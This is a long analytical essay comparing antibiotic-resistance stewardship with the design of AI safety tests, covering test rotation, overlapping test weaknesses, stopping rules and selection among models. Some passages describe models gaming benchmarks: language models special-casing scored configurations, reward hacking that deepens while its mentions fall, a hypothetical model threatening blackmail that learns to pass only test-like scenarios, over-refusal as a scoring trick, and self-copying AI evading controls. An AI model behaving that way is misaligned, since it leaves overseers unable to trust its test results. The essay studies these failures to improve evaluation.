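Sometimes a mutation that protects bacteria against one drug makes them more vulnerable to another. Biologists call this collateral sensitivity, the opposite of cross-resistance. If resistance to drug A makes bacteria more vulnerable to drug B, then B works better against the survivors of A than it would have against the original population. If resistance to B also restores vulnerability to A, the doctor can switch back.

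This works only if resistance to each drug makes the bacteria more vulnerable to the other. Timing matters too, since in simulations the chance of wiping out the bacteria depends strongly on how often the drug changes. If some mutations protect against A without creating the weakness, treatment will favour those mutations and alternating the drugs will stop working. The benefit comes from attacking the surviving bacteria soon after they appear, which supports alternating drugs within one patient but gives little support for changing a ward's preferred drug every few months.

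The European trial didn't test this idea. All three of its drug classes belong to one family, the beta-lactams, so some bacteria can resist more than one by the same means. In their account of the trial's design, Van Duijn and Bonten acknowledge that drugs with different mechanisms might have shown a larger effect. They used only beta-lactams because resistance had left European units with few other choices.

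Tests can have opposite weaknesses as well. The models described earlier that refuse any prompt containing an alarming word do well on a test of harmful requests. But they would fail a test of harmless requests that contain the same words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Relying more on this trick raises a model's score on the first test and lowers its score on the second.

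With drugs, this pattern suggests alternating. With tests, it suggests using both at once. If a developer selected for refusals in one round and for helpfulness in the next, the models might simply swing back and forth. Patients can take only so many drugs together before the side effects outweigh the benefit, but running five tests does a model no harm. (No medical source makes this comparison, and the rest of this section's applications of medical findings to tests are also inferences.)

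### What a second test adds

"Rotating tests" could mean replacing some of the items in one test, alternating between different tests, or requiring candidate models to pass several tests. A different test might expose a model whose trick works on every item of one kind, but new items of that kind won't, just as a fresh batch of penicillin won't kill bacteria that resist penicillin.

How much a second test helps depends on whether the same misaligned models pass both. In the earlier example, filtering 1,000 models with one test left 180, half of them aligned. Suppose the developer gives these 180 a second test that also passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and whose errors are independent of the first test's. Then 81 of the 90 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so the chance that a remaining model is aligned rises from 50% to 90%.

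Now suppose the tests share a weakness, so that half of the misaligned models that passed the first test also pass the second. The developer is left with 81 aligned models and 45 misaligned ones, and the chance that a remaining model is aligned rises to only 64%.

The developer could easily miss this overlap, because each test looks fine when studied alone. Of the 900 original misaligned models, 810 failed the first test. If 45 of those would have passed the second, along with 45 of the 90 that passed the first, then the second test passes 90 of the 900 overall, which is the 10% its makers promised. To find the overlap, someone has to measure the second test's false-pass rate on unsafe models that have already passed the first. The developer might build such models deliberately, so that it knows which ones are unsafe.

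This is cross-resistance between tests. It can also develop during training, even when the developer holds out the second test. In small experiments in 2026, training a model against one detector of bad behaviour sometimes weakened another detector that the researchers had held out. A developer therefore needs evidence that two tests fail independently, and can't assume they do just because different people wrote them or they look different.

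Requiring more tests rejects more aligned models, even when the tests are independent. Each test in this example wrongly rejects 10% of the aligned models, so two tests leave 81 of the original 100, and ten would leave about 35. Running the second test only on models that passed the first reduces exposure and leaves the same models at the end. It takes 1,180 runs, compared with 2,000 for running both tests on all 1,000 models.

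### Alternating tests from round to round

The results change when the developer builds new models from the survivors. Suppose, as before, that each survivor has one descendant, which is as aligned as its parent and can pass any test its parent passed. The table shows what is left after two rounds if the developer has two tests, A and B. The last column assumes that half of the misaligned models that pass one test would also pass the other.

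| Tests used | Aligned models left | Chance of alignment, independent tests | Chance of alignment, overlapping tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in both rounds | 90 | 50% | 50% |
| A or B at random for each model, in each round | About 86 | 63% | 56% |
| A in the first round, B in the second | 81 | 90% | 64% |
| Both tests in both rounds | 81 | 90% | 64% |

Rotating tests on a strict schedule works better than choosing them at random, the reverse of what Bergstrom and colleagues predicted for drugs in hospitals. Hospitals rotate drugs slowly compared with the spread of bacteria, so random mixing exposes bacteria to a new drug sooner. A developer can change the test every round, so that every family of models gets a new one immediately. Random choice gives half the models a test that their parents have already passed, and those models learn nothing new from it.

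The advantage depends on switching that fast. A developer that runs 20 rounds a year and changes its test every January is like a hospital that cycles its drugs slowly. In this simplified case, 19 of the 20 rounds would add nothing. In reality the models vary from round to round, so new ways of passing the test would also have time to accumulate over those 19 rounds.

Reusing test A in a third round is useless because all the descendants can still pass it. A developer with two tests therefore gets two informative results for each family of models. Alternating the tests spreads those results out over time, but the developer still needs a third test to get another.

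The new test also has to detect something the old one missed. In Eicher's simulation, changing the questions was associated with better models only in a run where the evaluator also improved.

### Replacing prompts when they wear out

MLCommons, a non-profit that develops industry benchmarks, has the most detailed public plan for keeping a safety benchmark fresh. Its AILuminate benchmark began with 24,000 human-written prompts covering 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons runs the test privately and holds some prompts in reserve. In 2026 it was building a Continuous Prompt Stewardship System for deciding when to start using the reserved prompts.

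The system is meant to work roughly as follows:

1. Measure how well each prompt still separates one model from another.
2. Retire prompts when the measurements show a decline, for example because nearly every model now passes them.
3. Bring in reserve prompts, and recalculate how well the whole set covers the hazards, levels of difficulty and varieties of language.
4. Use any gaps to decide what new prompts people should write.

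The measurements draw on item response theory, which the makers of school and medical exams use to judge their questions. In a common version of it,

chance of a safe response = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is how safe the model is, b is how difficult the prompt is, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If a is 2, a model one unit above the prompt's difficulty responds safely 88% of the time, and a model one unit below does so 12% of the time. If a drops to 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, and the prompt has become much less useful. (MLCommons has not yet published its exact formulas.)

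This resembles the informed switching that Kouyos and colleagues simulated, because a measurement triggers the change rather than the calendar. But the hospital's laboratory can check directly whether a strain resists a drug, while MLCommons has no such check for a false pass. It has to estimate θ from the models' responses to the prompts themselves, so a model with a trick that works on every prompt will look very safe. The prompts will also seem to work well, because they will still separate models that have the trick from models that don't.

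Once every model has the trick, nearly all of them will pass and the system will retire the prompts, just as it would if the models had really become safe. The replacement prompts help only if they are different enough that the trick doesn't work on them. MLCommons also plans to watch for prompts whose results start to correlate, which might reveal a trick that works on one group of prompts.

MLCommons supports its case with scores from BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmark quality. Among 26 AI benchmarks, the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons is describing its own product, although it calls BenchRisk independent. The score is also for the original benchmark with its reserve prompts, so it doesn't show that the new system works. MLCommons expects AILuminate to degrade without maintenance.

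MLCommons wants to get more varied prompts by taking them from a much wider group of writers, including approved members of the public. This could make it harder to keep the test private, because each new writer would know some of the prompts.

### How rarely anyone updates a benchmark

Most safety benchmarks probably have nothing like this system. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers from universities and companies between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one updated his benchmark regularly. He gives each set of prompts an estimated expiry date, because he expects AI models to absorb anything he publishes. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to.

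They knew about the risks but lacked the time, money and incentive to address them. Several brought up leaked prompts, Goodhart's law and benchmarks that every model now passes, even though the interviewers had tried to focus on a different problem. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but never found out whether anybody was using it.

The interviews can't show what share of benchmarks goes without updates, because they covered only five people, recruited mostly through the interviewers' own contacts and social media. The reasons these people gave are plausible, though, and would apply to many others. The participants in industry also said they don't rely on published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They use internal tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and records of real use, which change all the time. A published benchmark that nobody maintains may therefore do less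 damage inside those companies than it seems to, and more among outsiders who have no other evidence.

### Scores that no longer compare

The developers in those interviews wanted benchmarks to measure progress and to allow comparisons across the industry. Changing the test makes both harder, because a score of 90% means little unless the reader knows which items produced it. Medicine doesn't have this problem, because a patient who recovers has recovered whichever drug was used.

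Suppose a model passes 90% of the items on the old version of a safety test but would pass only 86% on the new version. If its successor passes 89% on the new version, the successor is three points better, even though its score is a point lower than the old model's original score. A four-point drop between versions is quite possible. The rebuilt ImageNet test produced much larger drops, and researchers could compare the models only because they ran them all on both versions.

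New items also add noise. If two models are tested on different sets of 1,000 items and each passes about 90%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Similar models tested on the same items tend to fail on the same ones, so much of that error cancels out. A developer that replaces every item each time will struggle to detect small improvements or declines.

If the pass mark stays at 92% while the items get harder, the developer will reject models that would have passed the year before. Staff who can choose between versions of the test then have a reason to prefer the easier one.

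Exam boards deal with this by repeating some questions from year to year and using them to adjust the other scores. A safety benchmark could do the same, but the repeated items are the most likely to become unreliable. Suppose the old model passed 90% of all items. The new model passes 98% of the repeated items, because they leaked into its training data, and 90% of the fresh ones, which are no harder than the old. Anyone who trusts the repeated items will conclude that the new model is eight points safer and that the fresh items are eight points harder. They will then adjust its score on the fresh items up to 98%, so the leak will distort those results too.

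It would be safer to run a few retired models on the new version and keep their responses away from the people building the next model. This measures the change in difficulty without relying on the old items. The developer has to keep the retired models usable, and an outside organisation such as MLCommons can run the comparison only while companies give it access to them.

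## Completing the course and testing to the end

Restriction and rotation guide the choice of drug or test, and the third rule, completing the course, is about when to stop. Most experts no longer accept that rule as a general defence against resistance, but a developer still has good reason to finish a planned test.

### From "use enough" to "finish every course"

Fleming's Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), introduced the warning with an imaginary Mr X, who buys penicillin for a sore throat. He takes too little to kill the bacteria but enough to make them resistant. He then infects his wife, who dies of a pneumonia that penicillin can't cure. Fleming drew the moral, "If you use penicillin, use enough."

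Fleming's warning was about dose. Bacteria had become resistant in the laboratory, and occasionally in patients, after exposure to concentrations too weak to kill them. He did not mention how long treatment should last, so his warning applies to a patient who takes half a dose for two weeks but not to one who takes a full dose for three days.

The concern that treatment needed to be long may have come from an earlier case. Llewelyn, Fitzpatrick and colleagues point to Albert Alexander in *The antibiotic course has had its day* (2017). Howard Florey's team treated him with penicillin in 1941, and had so little of the drug that they recovered it from his urine to reuse. He improved, but the supply ran out and he died. There was no evidence that his bacteria had become resistant.

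Even so, early courses were often short. Sheppard (2022), in *Short-course antibiotic therapy*, describes a 1945 study in which doctors stopped penicillin two or three days after pneumonia patients had improved and lost their fever. Only 3 of 54 relapsed. One had been treated for only one day, and the other two had a different strain the second time, so these were probably new infections. Fixed courses of one or two weeks came later. Sheppard suggests several reasons, including the difficulty of checking outpatients every day and doctors' experience with tuberculosis, which does need long treatment. The exact lengths were often arbitrary. *Ethics of Antibiotic Course Duration* notes that they tend to be multiples of five or seven days, perhaps because a week has seven days.

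According to *Duration of antibiotic treatment for common infections in English primary care*, family doctors then learned that a course should be long enough to prevent resistance, although the evidence concerned penicillin doses that were too low rather than courses that were too short. In 2016 the World Health Organization was still telling patients to finish every prescription, on the grounds that stopping early promotes resistant bacteria.

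### Why longer treatment can make resistance worse

Llewelyn and colleagues argue that the advice to complete the course increases the risk of resistance it is meant to reduce. Fleming was worried about resistance in the bacteria causing the infection. Most of the resistance that now threatens patients arises in bacteria that the treatment isn't targeting, such as *E. coli* and *S. aureus*, and each extra day of treatment exposes them to more of the antibiotic. *Streptococcus pyogenes*, the bacterium in Fleming's example, has never become resistant to penicillin.

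Aggressive treatment can also favor resistant pathogens within the infection being treated. *The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy* (Read, Day and Huijben, 2011) describes two opposing effects. Killing pathogens quickly leaves fewer to mutate, which is the usual argument for aggressive treatment, but if some are already resistant, it removes their competitors. In mice with malaria, resistant parasites stayed relatively scarce without treatment but took over after four days of a drug that killed the susceptible ones. Read and colleagues estimate that if a resistant strain starts as less than 1% of an infection, aggressive treatment could increase its spread to other hosts more than a hundredfold.

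Which effect is larger depends on the disease. A person with malaria may carry a trillion parasites by the time treatment starts, so a resistant mutant may well be among them already. Read and colleagues think aggressive treatment is probably right for HIV because the virus mutates so readily inside a patient. They base most of their case on malaria, and "aggressive" covers high doses as well as long courses, so their argument doesn't show how long to treat a bacterial infection.

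In *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, Day and Read (2016) modeled the two effects mathematically. As drug pressure increases, the risk of resistance typically rises to a single peak and then falls. The safest treatment within any range is therefore either the lightest or the heaviest. Fleming's advice to use enough makes sense if the patient would otherwise be near the peak. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017) used a related model in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* and found cases where containing an infection, rather than trying to eliminate it, more than doubled the time before treatment failed.

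### Trials of shorter courses

The BALANCE trial tested a shorter course of antibiotics for a dangerous kind of infection. Daneman, Rishu and colleagues (2025), in *Antibiotic Treatment for 7 versus 14 Days in Patients with Bloodstream Infections*, randomly assigned 3,608 hospital patients in seven countries to one week of antibiotics or two. Within 90 days, 14.5% of the one-week group and 16.1% of the two-week group had died. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the shorter course if they could rule out a death rate more than four percentage points higher. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.0 points lower to 0.8 points higher, and its upper end was well below the limit. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Significant Publications on Infectious Diseases Pharmacotherapy in 2024*, report that relapses were 0.4 points more common after the shorter course, a difference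 that could be due to chance.

The result doesn't cover every bloodstream infection. The trial excluded patients with *S. aureus* infections, severely weakened immune systems or infections known to need long treatment. *Possible reluctance to shorten antibiotic duration in Gram-negative bacteremia* points out that doctors also kept a third of the eligible patients out of the trial. Those may have been the patients they worried about most. Of the patients assigned to one week of treatment, 23.1% were treated for longer, but an analysis of patients treated as assigned gave a similar result.

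BALANCE shows much less about resistance. Infections with resistant bacteria were infrequent in both groups, according to *Trial supports shorter antibiotic treatment for bloodstream infections*, a report from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. *Impact of Antibiotic Duration on Gut Microbiome Composition and Antimicrobial Resistance* (Armstrong, Kulikova and colleagues, 2025) looked for resistance genes in the gut bacteria of some of the patients and found no difference between one week of treatment and two. But the researchers had calculated that they needed 125 patients for the main comparison, and only 41 had the necessary samples. An older trial in ventilator patients with pneumonia is more informative. Sheppard reports that when infections came back, multidrug-resistant bacteria were more common after a 15-day course than after an 8-day one.

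Cancer patients with febrile neutropenia are a harder test of short courses. They have a fever and too few neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, so doctors have traditionally continued antibiotics until the neutrophil count recovers. *Early discontinuation vs. continuation of empirical antibiotics in patients with cancer* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 randomised trials with 1,692 participants. Stopping early shortened treatment by an average of 3.4 days, with no detectable increase in deaths.

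Only four of those trials reported whether patients acquired multidrug-resistant bacteria. The odds of acquiring them were 13% lower with early stopping, but the confidence interval ran from 77% lower to more than three times as high. Wang and colleagues call this result inconclusive and rightly warn against taking it as reassurance.

The results also depended on when doctors stopped the antibiotics. In three older trials, doctors stopped them while patients still had a fever, and treatment failed about three times as often as when doctors continued. In newer trials, doctors waited until the fever had gone and the patient was stable, and there was no such increase.

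For many infections, there is good evidence that shorter courses are safe and weaker evidence that they reduce resistance. The evidence for the old claim that stopping early causes resistance is weaker still. Llewelyn and colleagues found no clinical trial that showed this for the opportunistic bacteria that now cause most concern.

### Tuberculosis, and advice to patients

Tuberculosis comes much closer to Fleming's scenario. Resistant mutants can arise in the infection being treated, and the patient can then pass them on. This happened in early trials that used one drug at a time, which is why doctors now combine several. Treatment takes months, and patients often feel well long before all the bacteria are dead. Someone who stops at that point risks a relapse and may help a resistant strain spread.

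Longer treatment is sometimes better for reasons other than resistance. In children under two with ear infections, ten days of antibiotics cured 84% and five days cured 66%. Llewelyn and colleagues say the difference was in how long symptoms lasted, not in resistance. One trial found that patients with infected artificial joints did worse with six weeks of treatment than with twelve.

Patients should follow their prescriber's advice and ask before stopping early. In *Stop antibiotics when you feel better?*, Borek, Ledda and colleagues (2024) support replacing "complete the course" with "take as advised", but they found no study establishing that patients in primary care can safely stop when they feel better. According to the University of Cape Town's *Stopping antibiotic courses when the patient feels better* (2017), the South African Antibiotic Stewardship Programme was more cautious and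 said guidelines should stay the same until there was more evidence.

### Running the whole test

The rule has two possible counterparts in safety testing. A developer could run the whole planned test even when the early results look good, or could keep correcting a fault after the test stops showing it. (The medical sources discuss neither, and the calculations that follow are illustrations.)

Suppose a model responds unsafely to 1% of prompts. The chance that it gets through 100 independent prompts without a failure is 0.99^100, or 37%. If a developer runs the test five times, each with 100 fresh prompts, the chance of at least one run without a failure is 1 − (1 − 0.37)^5, or 90%. Reporting only that run would make the model look safer than it is. Across all 500 prompts, the chance of no failures is only 0.7%.

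| True failure rate | Chance that one run of 100 is clean | Chance of at least one clean run in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 37% | 90% |
| 3% | 5% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 3% |

Here the developer is choosing among one model's results, rather than picking the best of 20 candidates. This can happen without any intent to cheat. For example, the software might crash halfway through a run, or someone might find a bug in the grading program. Each rerun may be justified, but staff will probably look harder for bugs after a bad score than after a good one.

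Stopping a single run at a favourable moment causes a similar problem. Suppose the developer will release a model if it fails at most 5% of the prompts, and the model being tested has a true failure rate of 10%. If the developer runs all 100 prompts, the model has about a 6% chance of passing. If the developer checks after every 20 prompts and stops as soon as the failure rate is 5% or lower, the chance rises to about 45%. Most of the increase comes from the first check, because the model has a 39% chance of failing at most one of the first 20 prompts.

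A fixed stopping rule prevents this. Before the test starts, the developer writes down the number of prompts, the pass mark and the faults that would make a run invalid. Afterwards it reports every run it started, including the invalid ones.

The developer can still stop early once the result is certain. If the rule allows five failures in 100 prompts, the model fails the test on the sixth, and stopping there keeps the remaining prompts unused. However, the developer shouldn't treat the failure rate at that point as an ordinary estimate, because a failure triggered the stop.

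A developer can also plan for an early pass. Suppose it wants five checks, and wants a model that fails 10% of prompts to have no more than a 5% chance of passing at any of them. One simple method is to allow a 1% chance of error at each check. Sixty clean prompts would then be enough to stop, but forty would not, because such a model would get through forty without a failure 1.5% of the time.

### What a clean run can prove

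A run with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean prompts in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. After 100 clean prompts, the developer can say the failure rate is probably below about 3%, and after 300, below 1%. More precisely, if the rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

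These bounds can look better than they are. After 3,000 clean prompts the failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 unsafe responses in a million conversations. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 clean prompts.

The bound holds only if the developer fixed n in advance and didn't pick the run from several. As the table shows, a model that fails 3% of prompts has a 22% chance of producing at least one clean run in five attempts, so a developer who picks that run and applies the formula will be wrong far more often than 5% of the time. The prompts also have to be independent and resemble the ones the developer cares about. If 300 prompts are rewordings of ten scenarios, the right bound may be closer to 3/10 than to 3/300.

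An extra 200 prompts add no exposure if the developers still learn only whether the model passed, so the medical objection to long courses doesn't apply here.

### Correcting a fault after the test stops showing it

Continuing to correct a fault is closer to what doctors used to tell patients about completing a course of antibiotics. In this version of the analogy, the corrective training corresponds to the drug, and the test is more like a thermometer.

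Suppose a model threatens blackmail in 20% of test scenarios. The developer trains it on examples of better behaviour until it makes no threats in 300 scenarios. By the 3/n bound, it might still threaten blackmail in up to 1% of scenarios like these, which is a reason to continue training. More training might lower that rate, but 300 scenarios would be too few to show much of the improvement.

But the model may have learned only to behave well in scenarios that look like the test. More of the same training would then strengthen that habit and leave the rate of blackmail elsewhere near 20%. The developer would see a clean test result whether or not this had happened. Google's small training run, described earlier, is a warning because mentions of reward hacking fell while signs of the hacking itself rose.

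If the developer corrects the fault only by penalising the model for failing the test, the penalties end once it passes consistently, and further training will change very little. To keep correcting the fault, the developer needs another source of training, such as new examples of good behaviour.

Doctors treating pneumonia tend to have the opposite problem, and will often treat for too long if they wait for every symptom to clear. In *When to Stop Antibiotics in the Critically Ill?*, Nielsen, Dean and colleagues (2024) report that antibiotics eliminate 94% of the bacteria that cause pneumonia within three days, while the patient's temperature and oxygen levels may take six days to improve. A developer whose test has just come back clean is more like a tuberculosis patient who feels well, and may stop too soon.

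Some doctors get round the problem by measuring procalcitonin, a substance in the blood that they can use to track a patient's response to treatment. Nielsen and colleagues cite a review of 26 intensive care trials in which using procalcitonin to decide when to stop treatment shortened it by 1.8 days on average, without worse outcomes.

A developer also needs a held-out test that presents the fault in another form. The developer could run it before the correction, again when the first test comes back clean, and again after further training. If the rate of blackmail on the held-out test goes from 20% to 8% to 2%, the extra training is probably removing the fault. If it goes from 20% to 18% and stays there, the training has mostly removed the signs that the first test could detect. A hundred scenarios at each stage would distinguish 18% from 2%, but the developer would need about 4,700 at each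 stage for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

The medical rule therefore doesn't determine how long a developer should keep correcting a model. That depends on the results of the second test, and too much correction causes problems of its own, such as a model that refuses harmless requests. The case for running a planned test to the end rests only on probability and doesn't depend on bacteria becoming resistant.

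## Where the comparison fails because developers choose which models survive

Borrowing rules from antibiotic stewardship makes sense only if a safety test becomes less effective for roughly the same reasons as a drug. That assumption rests on five premises. Three hold fairly well for AI models, but the other two mostly fail because developers change their models on purpose and can profit when an unsafe model passes.

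| Premise | Bacteria under a drug | Models under a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Variants differ in whether they get through | True: a few cells resist | True: some unsafe candidates pass |
| Successors inherit the trait | True | Mostly true if the developer builds on a kept checkpoint or reuses its recipe |
| The drug or test determines which variants have successors | Mostly true during treatment | True only as far as the developer acts on the scores |
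| New variants arise without regard to the drug or test | Very nearly true | **False** whenever someone uses the results to design the next model |
| Whoever applies the drug or test gains nothing from resistance | True | **Often false**: a false pass gives the developer a model to release |

(Writers who compare tests with antibiotics don't set out their argument in this form, so the list is a reconstruction.)

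Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction are also the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set for natural selection in 1970. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions don't specify where the variation comes from or who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them as fully as the selection of bacteria by a drug in a petri dish. False passes can therefore build up in a family of models even though the last two premises fail. But the failure of those premises makes it doubtful that methods for slowing resistance in hospitals will also work for developers.

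The evidence for inheritance extends beyond building on one checkpoint. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) treats models as biological generations when developers retrain them on other models' output or combine them by averaging their weights. Gilestro tested the analogy with sexual and asexual reproduction in several kinds of trained network, including large language models, and found that it generally held.

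The premise about successors is weaker, because developers consider cost, speed and capability as well as a safety score, and other people's decisions matter too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training a single model to the growth of one organism. It compares natural selection to the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban.

### Changes aimed at the score

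Bacteria become resistant through chance mutations, which are rare, but there are a great many bacteria. In the earlier example, one cell in 100 million resisted a drug, so an infection of 10 billion cells would contain about 100 resistant ones before treatment began. If a developer changed 40 candidate models at random, with the same odds for each, the chance of producing even one resistant model would be about one in 2.5 million. If developers worked that way, they could reuse a test for decades.

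Unlike mutations in bacteria, the changes developers make to models are not random. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, makes a similar contrast in its description of a 2026 paper on AI systems that evolve. It says such systems could pass on traits they had acquired and improve by design.

An experiment on computer code suggests how quickly targeted changes can defeat a test. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, speed up programs that run on graphics chips. In each round, the model received the current program and detailed results, then proposed a revision. The system kept the revision only if it scored better. Gallego then ran the best-scoring program on a configuration not used in the search, such as a different problem size.

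Of 65 searches, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the original on the configurations used for scoring. In 16 of those (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Gallego's audit attributed two of the 16 to hardware limits that left no room for improvement. In most of the others, the program treated the scored configurations as special cases. One program by Claude Opus 4.7 ran about eight times as fast as the original on the scored configurations but 10% slower on the held-out one.

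Nobody had asked the models to cheat, and they never saw the held-out results. But three of the task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration by mistake, and some of the winning programs contained code written specifically for it. These programs passed the held-out check easily. When Gallego repeated those tasks with the information removed, all four cases of such code disappeared.

These candidates were programs scored on speed, so the 30% cannot be used to estimate how often safety scores mislead. But the procedure is close to what a safety team does when it reads the failures, changes the model and keeps the better version. Such a search can find tricks without a large population of candidates, and the detailed feedback that helps a team fix faults also helps it find tricks. Aimed changes still have a benefit, since 70% of the improvements in the experiment were real.

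### A doctor wants no survivors

A doctor succeeds if a drug kills every bacterium, but a developer whose test rejects every candidate model has nothing to release. The developer will have spent a great deal of money by then, so it is unlikely to give up on releasing one.

A developer can delete a whole family of models if it hasn't released the weights, whereas a hospital can't recall a resistant strain once it has spread. The developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose it saves one after each of ten rounds, and an audit of the last one reveals a trick for passing the test. If audits of the earlier checkpoints show that the trick first appeared in round six, the developer can restart from round five and lose only five rounds of work.

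If the developer goes back but then repeats the same training and selects on the same test, the trick may well return, because whatever produced it hasn't changed. The developer also has to discover the trick some other way, because the trick defeats that test.

Adding a second criterion can be much cheaper. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each was safe. People had labelled 52.7% of the 571 records unsafe. The main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

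F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

which here is 0.690. That beat five of the 21 real models in the comparison. A second score, for the share of safe records that a model correctly accepts, exposes the trick at once, because the program gets zero.

The remaining option is to keep making new candidate models until one passes. Medicine has no equivalent, since no doctor tries one strain after another in the hope of finding one that the drug fails to kill. A developer may not think of this as hoping the test will fail, because searching for a model that passes looks much like searching for a safe one, and the two differ only when the test is wrong.

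### Selective breeding is a closer comparison

Farmers and dog breeders want some of their animals to survive and reproduce, and they choose which ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development so far resembles domestication, because people decide which systems to develop, copy and abandon. They say people can steer evolution by designing the variants or by choosing among them, and they consider choosing more important. Even if every variant were random, the result would depend on what the people choosing wanted.

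Developers' control over which models survive can be reassuring, since breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or refusing to breed from them. But Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe," because breeders have also produced fighting dogs.

An essay published online in 2026 makes a similar comparison for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in many small steps during training. It argues that training is more like breeding than natural selection, because developers choose the text and tasks a model is trained on and the behaviour they reward. It adds that developers have one advantage over breeders, who must wait for a useful variation to appear, because gradient descent can adjust every weight directly and teach a model complicated ideas about what people want.

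The essay is about training, so its optimism doesn't necessarily apply to choosing among finished models. Someone comparing 20 checkpoints has to choose from what is there, like a breeder with 20 puppies. How well direct adjustment works also depends on its target. Gallego's language models also made precise, well-informed changes, but in many of the failed cases these changes improved the benchmark score and made everything else worse.

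Breeders can select only for what they can observe. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin on this limit: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, make much the same objection to the idea that human control is enough. They argue that people will judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour and will find it hard to test for rare catastrophic failures. A false pass is an example of this problem, since the developer selects for a visible trait, passing the test, and hopes that the model is also safe.

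Darwin also described unconscious selection, in which people unintentionally change a breed by keeping their favourite animals. Developers who choose which models to keep can likewise end up with models that pass a safety benchmark without being safe, even if they never meant to game it.

The antibiotic comparison does apply when AI systems reproduce without human control. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses an earlier paper by Müller and colleagues, which separates "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where AI systems copy themselves in the open and nobody sets the criteria. Müller's paper says that imperfect attempts to control systems in an ecosystem scenario would favour the ones best at getting round the controls, just as heavy use of antibiotics favours resistance. Boudry agrees about ecosystem scenarios, but thinks that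 current AI development is still firmly a breeder scenario. Testing candidate models inside a company is also a breeder scenario.

Breeding is also an imperfect guide, because nobody has ever bred an animal more intelligent than a human, as the science blog The NESS (2026) observes. Breeders' experience therefore can't show what happens when the animals might work out what the breeder is looking for.

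### How much safety one round of selection buys

Breeding comes with a formula that stewardship lacks. Farmers use it to predict how much a herd will improve if they breed from the best animals. For a developer who keeps the candidate with the highest score, it becomes

expected gain in true safety = r × i

where r is the correlation between test scores and true safety among the candidates. The other term, i, is the selection intensity, or how far the best score is expected to stand above the average. Both the gain and i are in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely the candidates are spread.

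When a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 20 candidate models, its benchmark score is expected to be about 1.87 standard deviations above the candidates' average (i). If the correlation between score and safety (r) is 0.5, the model's expected safety is about 0.93 standard deviations above average, or about the 82nd percentile. If r is only 0.1, the gain is 0.19 standard deviations, which puts the model at about the 58th percentile.

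| Candidates tested | Expected lead of the best score | Gain in true safety, r = 0.5 | Gain in true safety, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.32 |

The developer sees only the lead in the score, which is the same whether the test is good or bad. Improving the test usually helps more than adding candidates. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 20 candidates to 1,000 raises the gain from 0.19 to 0.32. Keeping the 20 candidates and raising the correlation to 0.2 increases the gain to 0.37.

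The formula assumes that the candidates are independent, that the developer chooses on the score alone, and that scores and true safety are jointly normal, so average safety rises linearly with the score. Linearity is the assumption most likely to fail, since a trick for passing can put an unsafe candidate at the top even if scores and safety are positively correlated across all 20. The formula also gives the gain for the chosen model only, and its successors keep just the part they inherit.

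A test wearing out can also be described as a fall in r. Suppose r drops from 0.5 in the first round to 0.3 in the second and 0.1 in the third. If each round starts from the model kept in the last one, with 20 new candidates that vary as much as before, the total gain is about 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.8 if r had stayed at 0.5. The models still become safer, but by less each round, while the scores suggest steady progress. A hospital can see more clearly that a drug is failing, because its patients don't recover.

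Nobody knows r for most safety benchmarks, so the figures of 0.5 and 0.1 in the table are only illustrations. Ulurmak and Kurban note that the difference between a benchmark score and the competence it stands for normally can't be estimated without measuring that competence in some other way. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmark scores tracked real progress in capability, but that AI researchers have not yet shown the same for safety. They say this is partly because people have to agree on what counts as safe, whereas a translation or a proof is right or wrong whoever checks it.

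### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-documented case of developers testing many variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by popularity. Users type a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Companies advertise the resulting rankings.

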